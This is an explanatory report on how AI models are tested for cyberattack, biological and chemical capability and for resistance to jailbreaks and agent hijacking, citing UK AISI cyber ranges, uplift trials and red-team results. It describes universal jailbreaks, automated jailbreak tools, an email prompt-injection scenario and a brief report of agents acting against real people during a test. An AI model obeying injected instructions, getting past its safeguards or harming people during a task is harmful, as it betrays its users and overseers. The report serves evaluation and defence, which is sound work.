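Each model works alone, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning, uses tokens, so the budget limits how long it can work on the attack.

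In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps lets testers distinguish a model that got stuck at step 5 from one that got stuck at step 30. The steps are probably not equally hard, though, so averaging 16 doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 had half the ability needed to finish.

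Mythos Preview could not finish the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which involves technology that controls industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the test showed little about how well it can attack industrial systems.

UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. This checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI sees such skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without help. If so, a developer could produce a capable hacking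 model without intending to.

The newer checkpoint's results also show a risk in UK AISI's idea of saving time by testing mostly on an earlier version of a model. Two versions with the same name performed noticeably differently, and only the newer one finished "Cooling Tower".

### What ten runs can show

Three successes in ten attempts don't mean that the model would succeed 30% of the time in the long run. A coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses may well be fair. Statisticians handle this by calculating a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of long-run success rates that fit the result reasonably well. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses this formula:

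[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. The formula assumes that runs are independent and conditions stay the same.

| Model | Range | Complete runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
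| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

One success in ten runs proves that a model can do something, but ten runs are far too few to measure how often it succeeds or to rank models whose results are close. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at "The Last Ones", a gap of three or more successes would still have appeared by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" is further evidence that it was better.

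Repeated failures also don't prove that a model can't do a task. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a long-run success rate of up to 28%. Even a rate of 11% would give an attacker about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. On a real network, the attempts might not be independent, because a failed one could alert the defenders.

More runs would narrow the intervals, but each run can take many hours and a lot of computing power. Testers would need about 100 runs to narrow the interval for a 30% success rate to about nine percentage points either side.

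### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Because ranges are expensive and UK AISI had only two in May, it tracks progress over time with a larger set of short, self-contained tasks. It uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a given chance of success. The institute focuses on an 80% chance.

Testers first give each task a length, which is the time a cyber expert would need to complete it. UK AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. The model then attempts every task, and the testers use its success rates to estimate the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes of expert time. The model would complete four out of five tasks of that length, provided they resemble the ones in the set.

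In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. A time horizon of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the first rate and about an hour and a half at the second.

The estimated doubling time is based on only a few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. Results from METR, a research nonprofit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. This makes it less likely that the trend comes from something peculiar to the British tasks.

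Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. They succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, many of which the trend implied they would still fail. But UK AISI cannot say how far above the trend they are, because its set of tasks has become too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time.

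UK AISI made the tasks harder than necessary by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and using a simple agent. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit lets the institute compare models, but the results understate what a user with a larger token budget could achieve.

In May the institute said it was unclear whether the two models marked an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain, especially for the longest tasks, which few experts have attempted. The evidence for rapid progress is strong, but forecasting when models will be able to carry out week-long attacks would mean extrapolating well past the longest task that anyone has tested.

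### Zero Energy

UK AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute worked on it for five months, with help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Zero Energy has stronger security than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not plant a route to the goal.

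Testers can score an attack even if they don't know how anyone would carry it out. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC had reviewed the test's design without finding a complete route to the goal. UK AISI could still check success automatically, because the model had to produce a particular administrator's credential from the research part of the network.

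UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range. On 1 December its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

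GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth run cut short by an unrelated infrastructure problem. The 95% intervals for their success rates start at 76% and 74%, so even these few runs show that both models succeed most of the time under the test conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in many headlines was the duration of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

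The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, just before OpenAI released the model, but the public learned the result only after the release.

An error in setting up the range gave the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though still no login credentials, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The runs therefore show what the models can do from partly inside a network, but they are poor evidence that the models could have broken in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the comparison between the models is probably fair. The institute plans to correct the error and test models starting both outside and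 inside the network.

UK AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could all improve the results. The models also worked without internet access, which a real attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that UK AISI had tightened its internet controls after agents in an earlier test acted against real people. But the "floor" applies only to this range, and the same models might do worse on a better-defended network.

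### The missing defenders

Most criticism of cyber ranges concerns how well they test attacks against active defenders. Large companies often have security staff who watch for suspicious activity, disconnect infected machines and lock accounts. "The Last Ones" had no such defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so an attack that a security team would have stopped within minutes scored the same as one that nobody would have noticed.

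There is some evidence that this matters. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a research project that built an open set of ranges, found in June that AI agents left warning signs when they faced defences and fell for honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to catch intruders. The agents also performed inconsistently from one run to the next. The project concluded that existing systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. The Astra models came out later, so the finding about consistency may no longer hold, but the Zero Energy results don't contradict the finding about stealth.

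UK AISI largely accepts the criticism. It wrote in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it promised ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy partly fulfils that promise. Its computers ran automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. UK AISI had also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

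In other ways Zero Energy may have been harder to attack than a real target, because it had no old, neglected systems and no real users to make mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

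That seems a fair reading. An organisation with weak security and nobody watching its network at night resembles UK AISI's ranges closely enough for the results to be worrying. For a bank with a round-the-clock security team, the most important question is whether an attack would succeed before the team stopped it, and the tests so far leave that open. Haigh also pointed out that defenders could detect such attacks, but that detection helps only if they respond in time.

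Another objection is that UK AISI switched off the safeguards against hacking that the public versions of the models have. This is the right choice for a capability test, but the results overstate what an ordinary user could do with the public versions. The safeguards may not protect anyone for long, because Haigh expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, and people can modify those models on their own computers.

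*When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the UK government is also trying out frontier models in its own cyber defence. These trials expose models to the clutter of real networks, which a range lacks. But they measure how well models help defenders who are already allowed on the network, so they can't replace a range in which defenders try to keep the model out.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Developers also use cyber tests to decide what precautions a model needs. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber level if it can independently find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities across many well-defended systems. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to receive this rating.

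The rating followed Astra's discovery of zero-days, according to *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026). This is evidence from real software, which capture-the-flag challenges cannot provide. But OpenAI's definition also requires the model to be able to exploit zero-days without help against many well-defended systems.

OpenAI made this judgement about its own model, using its own definition. Three months later, the Zero Energy results gave the judgement some outside support. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, presented them as backing the rating for both Astra models. The results are good evidence that the models can do original security research on their own, but weaker evidence for the "many well-defended systems" part of the definition, because UK AISI tested the models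 on one small network with no security team.

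## How do testers measure biological and chemical risk without making a weapon?

Testers can safely copy a hacking attack, but they can't let anyone make a pathogen or a nerve agent to find out how much a model helped. Every biological or chemical test therefore uses a harmless substitute, or proxy. An exam on laboratory methods is easy to run but only loosely resembles making a weapon. A trial in which volunteers do harmless work in a real laboratory is much closer, but it takes months and still leaves out steps an attacker would have to complete, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

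### Question sets

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio released in 2025. Its 322 questions describe laboratory experiments that have gone wrong and ask how to fix them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring 55% to 61%.

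These scores show that models have practical knowledge that many specialists lack, but not that a model could guide someone through making a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and doesn't measure misuse from start to finish.

Developers also use different parts of the test, which makes their scores hard to compare. Beam's developers used only the 107 text-only questions from a version with 279. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used 101 text-only questions and found that Meta's model did about as well as human experts. Both developers also ran SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which is more relevant to the threat because it asks about working with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider a high priority.

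The UK AI Security Institute wrote its own questions and keeps them private. Its biology and chemistry sets each have more than 280 open-ended questions, on topics such as designing experiments and interpreting the output of scientific software. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The institute found that models first beat the biology experts in early 2024. By late 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than those experts, which works out to a score of about 61%, and models' performance in chemistry was catching up quickly.

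Like UK AISI's hacking tasks, question sets become less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The paper found that many biology tasks no longer give testers useful information, but that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. A small rise in a model's average score could therefore hide a large rise in the skills that most concern testers.

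### DualChem

Testers have fewer good options in chemistry, which has no universally accepted benchmark, according to *onepot-Bench 0* (2026). In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. Scale told FedScoop that the government chose to start with chemistry (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

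DualChem is a chemistry test of 600 questions that experts selected and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. The questions are realistic, and their answers could be used for good or harm. For example, a question might be about how to carry out a process that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem. They generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. A chemist could spot many of the mistakes in answers like these and still benefit from the rest, but a novice might not know which answers to trust.

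Scale also found significant differences between the models' and experts' judgements of how risky each question was. Even when a model recognised that a question had a possible harmful use, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

Most people who ask an ambiguous question have a legitimate reason, so answering one isn't a failure in itself. But if a model's refusals don't depend on the risk, a developer can't rely on the model itself to separate dangerous requests from the rest. *onepot-Bench 0* similarly found that, on its own questions, many models either refused a lot of harmless chemistry or readily answered questions about controlled substances.

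Scale said it wanted to study how much a model could help a novice. The published accuracy figures can't show this, because they don't include people's scores with and without a model. Scale also hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields, so it has an interest in presenting this one as useful.

### Protocols and troubleshooting

ProtocolQA is a widely used set of 82 multiple-choice questions about protocols, the step-by-step instructions that laboratory scientists follow in an experiment. Each question contains a published protocol with an error added, and the model must choose which step needs fixing. Multiple choice makes the test easy to mark, but a model may recognise a correct answer that it couldn't have come up with.

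UK AISI gives models the harder task of writing whole protocols. Another model marks each protocol out of 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. The institute had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the marks. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. A high mark is good evidence that a competent scientist could make the protocol work, but not that a beginner could follow it.

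Experiments often fail even with good instructions, so UK AISI also tests whether models can diagnose problems. Human experts scored 44% on its biology troubleshooting questions. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model the institute tested did. The best scored a little over 80%. Models took much longer to learn to interpret photographs of laboratory work, but they overtook experts at that too in mid-2025.

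These questions still start with somebody describing the problem or photographing the right thing. A beginner might not notice that an experiment has gone wrong, and so wouldn't know to ask.

### Agents with biological design tools

Biologists do some of the preparation for an experiment entirely on a computer, so testers can give that work to an agent and check the result. UK AISI gave agents web search and specialist software and asked them to design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. The agents could find the right DNA sequences in online databases, even when the instructions named neither the sequences nor where to look. But they struggled to complete a design, making mistakes such as joining the pieces in the wrong order. UK AISI still thought that AI help might shorten the work from weeks to days.

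*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, reports that agents have since outperformed the median human expert on several computer tasks, including designing DNA fragments, automating laboratory work, and getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

Testers learn more from an agent test than from a question set, because the agent has to produce something usable, not just describe how to make it. But the agent's product is a file that someone still has to turn into a physical sample, and experts can't always tell from a design whether it will work.

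### Red-teaming by experts

In biological red-teaming, specialists pose as attackers, question the model at length, and judge how much its answers would help a real attacker. They can follow up on a vague answer or notice when the model solves a problem that usually holds people back, which a fixed list of questions might miss.

Some of this work may have to be done in classified settings, which the American testing agreements allow. For example, a specialist who knows why a past weapons programme failed can test whether the model would have solved the problem, but the question itself could help an attacker. UK AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks even for its unclassified tests.

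An alarming red-team report is strong evidence that a model can provide dangerous information. It is weaker evidence of how much the model helps, because the specialists might have found the same information without it, and there is usually no second group working without the model for comparison. The result also depends on which experts judged the model's answers, and when the work is secret, outsiders can't check whether other experts would agree.

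### Uplift on a computer

To measure what a model adds, testers need to compare people who have the model with people who don't. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, so that the groups are alike on average, and give only one group the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify how a study worked or what quantity it estimated. Researchers report uplift in several ways that can make the same result sound large or small.

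UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people with an AI model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate itself was less than 4.7 times as high. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the rate.

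Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, notes that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. The 4.16 figure presumably comes from a statistical adjustment, since the raw ratio is nearer 3.4.

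On the Virology Capabilities Test, these AI-assisted novices scored 28%, above the experts' 22% but far below what recent models score on their own. The novices evidently either failed to get the models' best answers or overruled correct ones. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's own score alone to measure what a novice could do with it.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the largest published test of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 153 volunteers who took part over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Four-fifths were undergraduates, half studied a biological subject, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry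 group that the leading AI developers set up. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

Seventy-six volunteers could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against biological misuse turned off. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the volunteers had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

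The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. Staff who checked the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
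| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this favourable to AI if AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and the main result's p-value was far above that.

Other results tended to favour the AI group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The tasks also included measuring liquids accurately and measuring RNA. The researchers broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group completed the step.

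Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that range. They put the chance that AI helped at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the measure they had registered beforehand.

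### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no uplift"

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. With numbers this small, the trial could detect only a very large effect.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rate without AI was 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

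Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect. A standard approximation for the smallest effect that meets this target is:

2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/n)

p₁ is the success rate without AI, p₂ is the rate with AI, and n is the number of people in each group. The two numbers in brackets correspond to a one-sided significance test at 0.05 and an 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.066 and n = 76, the right-hand side is about 0.40, so p₂ is about 0.20. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, AI would have had to roughly triple the success rate, from 5 people in 76 to about 15.

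By the same formula, a trial would have needed nearly 1,200 people in each group to detect a modest effect, in which AI raised the success rate by the estimated factor of 1.42, from 6.6% to 9.3%. Easier tasks or more weeks in the laboratory would probably be a cheaper way to get a clear answer.

The trial would still almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase in the success rate, because about a third of the AI group would then have finished. So it is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. The trial does not show whether the models gave beginners a smaller but useful advantage, and even a modest one could matter if very many people had access to a model.

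Uplift in a laboratory also doesn't translate directly into risk, because an attacker still needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid getting caught. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That conversion is a forecast with no data behind it.

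Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best direct evidence on hands-on uplift is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since then. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the 2025 trial, recommended repeating such studies regularly as models and users' skills change. UK AISI reported in December 2025, without giving figures, that novices in its internal studies could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no such link between AI use and success at growing cells. The link UK AISI reported may have arisen because the keenest volunteers both used the model more and worked harder.

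### Is knowledge or hands-on skill the bottleneck?

People disagree about why AI helped the volunteers so little. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and usually learned through practice. If so, a model could answer every exam question correctly and still be of limited use to a beginner. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus isn't as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping it works. Volunteers in both groups of the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

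The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the volunteers' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. It focused on DNA assembly, where volunteers first had to choose the right pieces and method, a problem they could solve entirely on a computer.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the original analysis had counted too many people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. It counted 56, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer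 make several of the mistakes that misled the volunteers, and cope better with poorly worded questions.

This shows that hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle, and it is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it doesn't show how much more. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work than the rest, in which case correct advice would have helped the others less than the 41% success rate suggests.

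Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the phrase "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. In their view, people can learn to handle laboratory equipment in days or weeks, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure can take years. They note that about 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, take part each year in a competition to engineer biological systems. They conclude that governments shouldn't count on inexperience to stop an attacker.

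The trial partly supports them. Growing cells relies heavily on careful technique, and the researchers had expected beginners to find it difficult, but more than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. Assembling DNA required more analysis on a computer, and far fewer people succeeded. Yet about 94% of all the volunteers failed to complete the core tasks, despite having a well-equipped laboratory and up to 156 hours. Basic technique seems to be a weaker barrier than many people assumed, but putting all the steps together is still hard.

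Automation could reduce the need for hands-on skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. Turner notes that the work doesn't establish that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system. Even so, a test of what a beginner can do by hand may eventually become a poor measure of risk.

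### From test results to a decision

A developer has to decide how to protect a model before anyone has settled these questions. Anthropic's decisions are the easiest to follow because it publishes long documents about its models, called system cards. Its 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 drew on several proxies: knowledge questions, virology tasks, expert red-teaming, and trials in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025). The company couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help, and its rule didn't require proof of danger, so it released the model with stronger protections. This rule makes sense when needless protections inconvenience some scientists but missing ones could lead to many deaths.

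Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use them. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the company's policy, explains that this level concerns existing weapons. CB-2 concerns help that a model might give well-resourced expert teams with new weapons.

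Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, partly because it could save even experts substantial time. The "probably" reflects the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, which, according to *Section 2* of an outside summary of the model's system card, relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model too, and says it gave that model the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

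High scores on questions and troubleshooting, together with experts' judgement, are enough reason to "treat" a model as CB-1 and take precautions, even without a trial in which beginners succeed. The null result from the 2025 laboratory trial wouldn't be a good reason to remove the precautions, since the trial used older models and could have missed a substantial effect.

CB-2 is much harder to test for. Beating a typical specialist on an exam is weak evidence that a model can replace the few people in the world who could help develop a new weapon. In September 2026, MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 and highlighted how heavily Anthropic's decision depends on labour-intensive evaluations. The most recent automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May. Tests that need so much expert time are slow to repeat for each new model and hard for outsiders to rerun.

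The decision also depends on the wording of the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to focus on whether a model could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. By May 2026, a model had to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it appears to raise the threshold, because a model could greatly help an expert team without being able to replace its best scientist. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It said this judgement was much less clear than for its previous models. With the same test results, Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold under the older wording.

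## How do testers find out whether people can defeat a model's safeguards or hijack its agents?

Some users try to defeat a model's safeguards to get help that the developer doesn't want it to give. Agents also face a different attack, in which the user is the victim. Suppose a user asks an agent to sort their email, and an outsider has sent a message with hidden instructions to forward the user's bank statements. If the agent obeys, the outsider has hijacked it.

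A defence against one attack may do nothing against the other. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents won't stop an agent from forwarding bank statements, because users often have good reasons to ask for that. Testers therefore assess safeguards mainly by how much expert work it takes to get past them, and hijacking by what share of attacks succeed and what damage a successful attack does. Both tests need a human attacker, unlike tests of whether an agent breaks security limits on its own.

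### Expert hours

UK AISI's red team looks for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. The AI Security Institute says its testers have found one for every system they have examined, and that the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Accuracy matters because a jailbreak could also make the model's answers worse.

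If every system fails a pass-or-fail test, testers can still tell good safeguards from bad ones by measuring how long each takes to defeat. Safes get similar ratings, based on how many minutes a skilled burglar with tools would need to open them.

In 2025, UK AISI reported a 40-fold difference in the time needed to defeat two models' safeguards against biological misuse requests, in tests six months apart. In the earlier test, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. In the later one, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

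The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which makes it sound more general than it was. The institute compared two unnamed systems on one of the most heavily defended topics. The result shows that a developer can build much stronger safeguards than were common a few months earlier, but not that most developers did so.

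Expert hours also measure only the effort of finding the attack. If the person who spends seven hours on it then publishes it, the next person may need only a few minutes. The amount of protection therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks the attack. The hours don't measure harm either. UK AISI cautions that a model may comply with a request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice couldn't use. How much an attacker would gain from biological help is a separate question.

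### Uneven protection

The results depend heavily on the topic. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the red team's leader, Xander Davies, reported that jailbreaking the model took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The model answers some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

One reason is that developers often add a second model to monitor conversations for a particular danger, and it may not check for others. Some topics are also easier to block. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but security staff routinely ask about hacking, so a strict filter on hacking would annoy many paying customers.

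Developers seem to have put more work into safeguards against hacking requests since then. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is close to the best result for biology in 2025, although the systems were different and the requests may not have been equally serious.

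Open-weight models have the weakest protection, and according to Davies they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. People who download a model can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests, and they can run it without any filters the developer uses alongside it.

### Counting the cost in dollars

Hours of human effort become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool might need little of their own time but spend a lot of money on computing.

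FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measures how much it costs an attacker, in dollars, to jailbreak a model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack that FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either model that cost less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak.

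Because FAR.AI names the models and tests them all the same way, buyers can use its results to compare developers, which they can't do with UK AISI's anonymous figures. But the $14,000 figure reflects how far FAR.AI's own search went, and someone with a better method might succeed for less. The sum would deter a casual attacker, but a foreign intelligence service could afford it.

### Flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems

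In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what CAISI and UK AISI had found in their systems. The accounts give few statistics but describe actual flaws and what the companies did about them.

The most serious flaw in OpenAI's account was the one in ChatGPT Agent mentioned earlier, which could have let an attacker impersonate the user. CAISI's attack, which worked about half the time, exploited flaws in ordinary software and also hijacked the model, so a conventional security team might have dismissed the software flaws as harmless, and an AI team might never have looked for them. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

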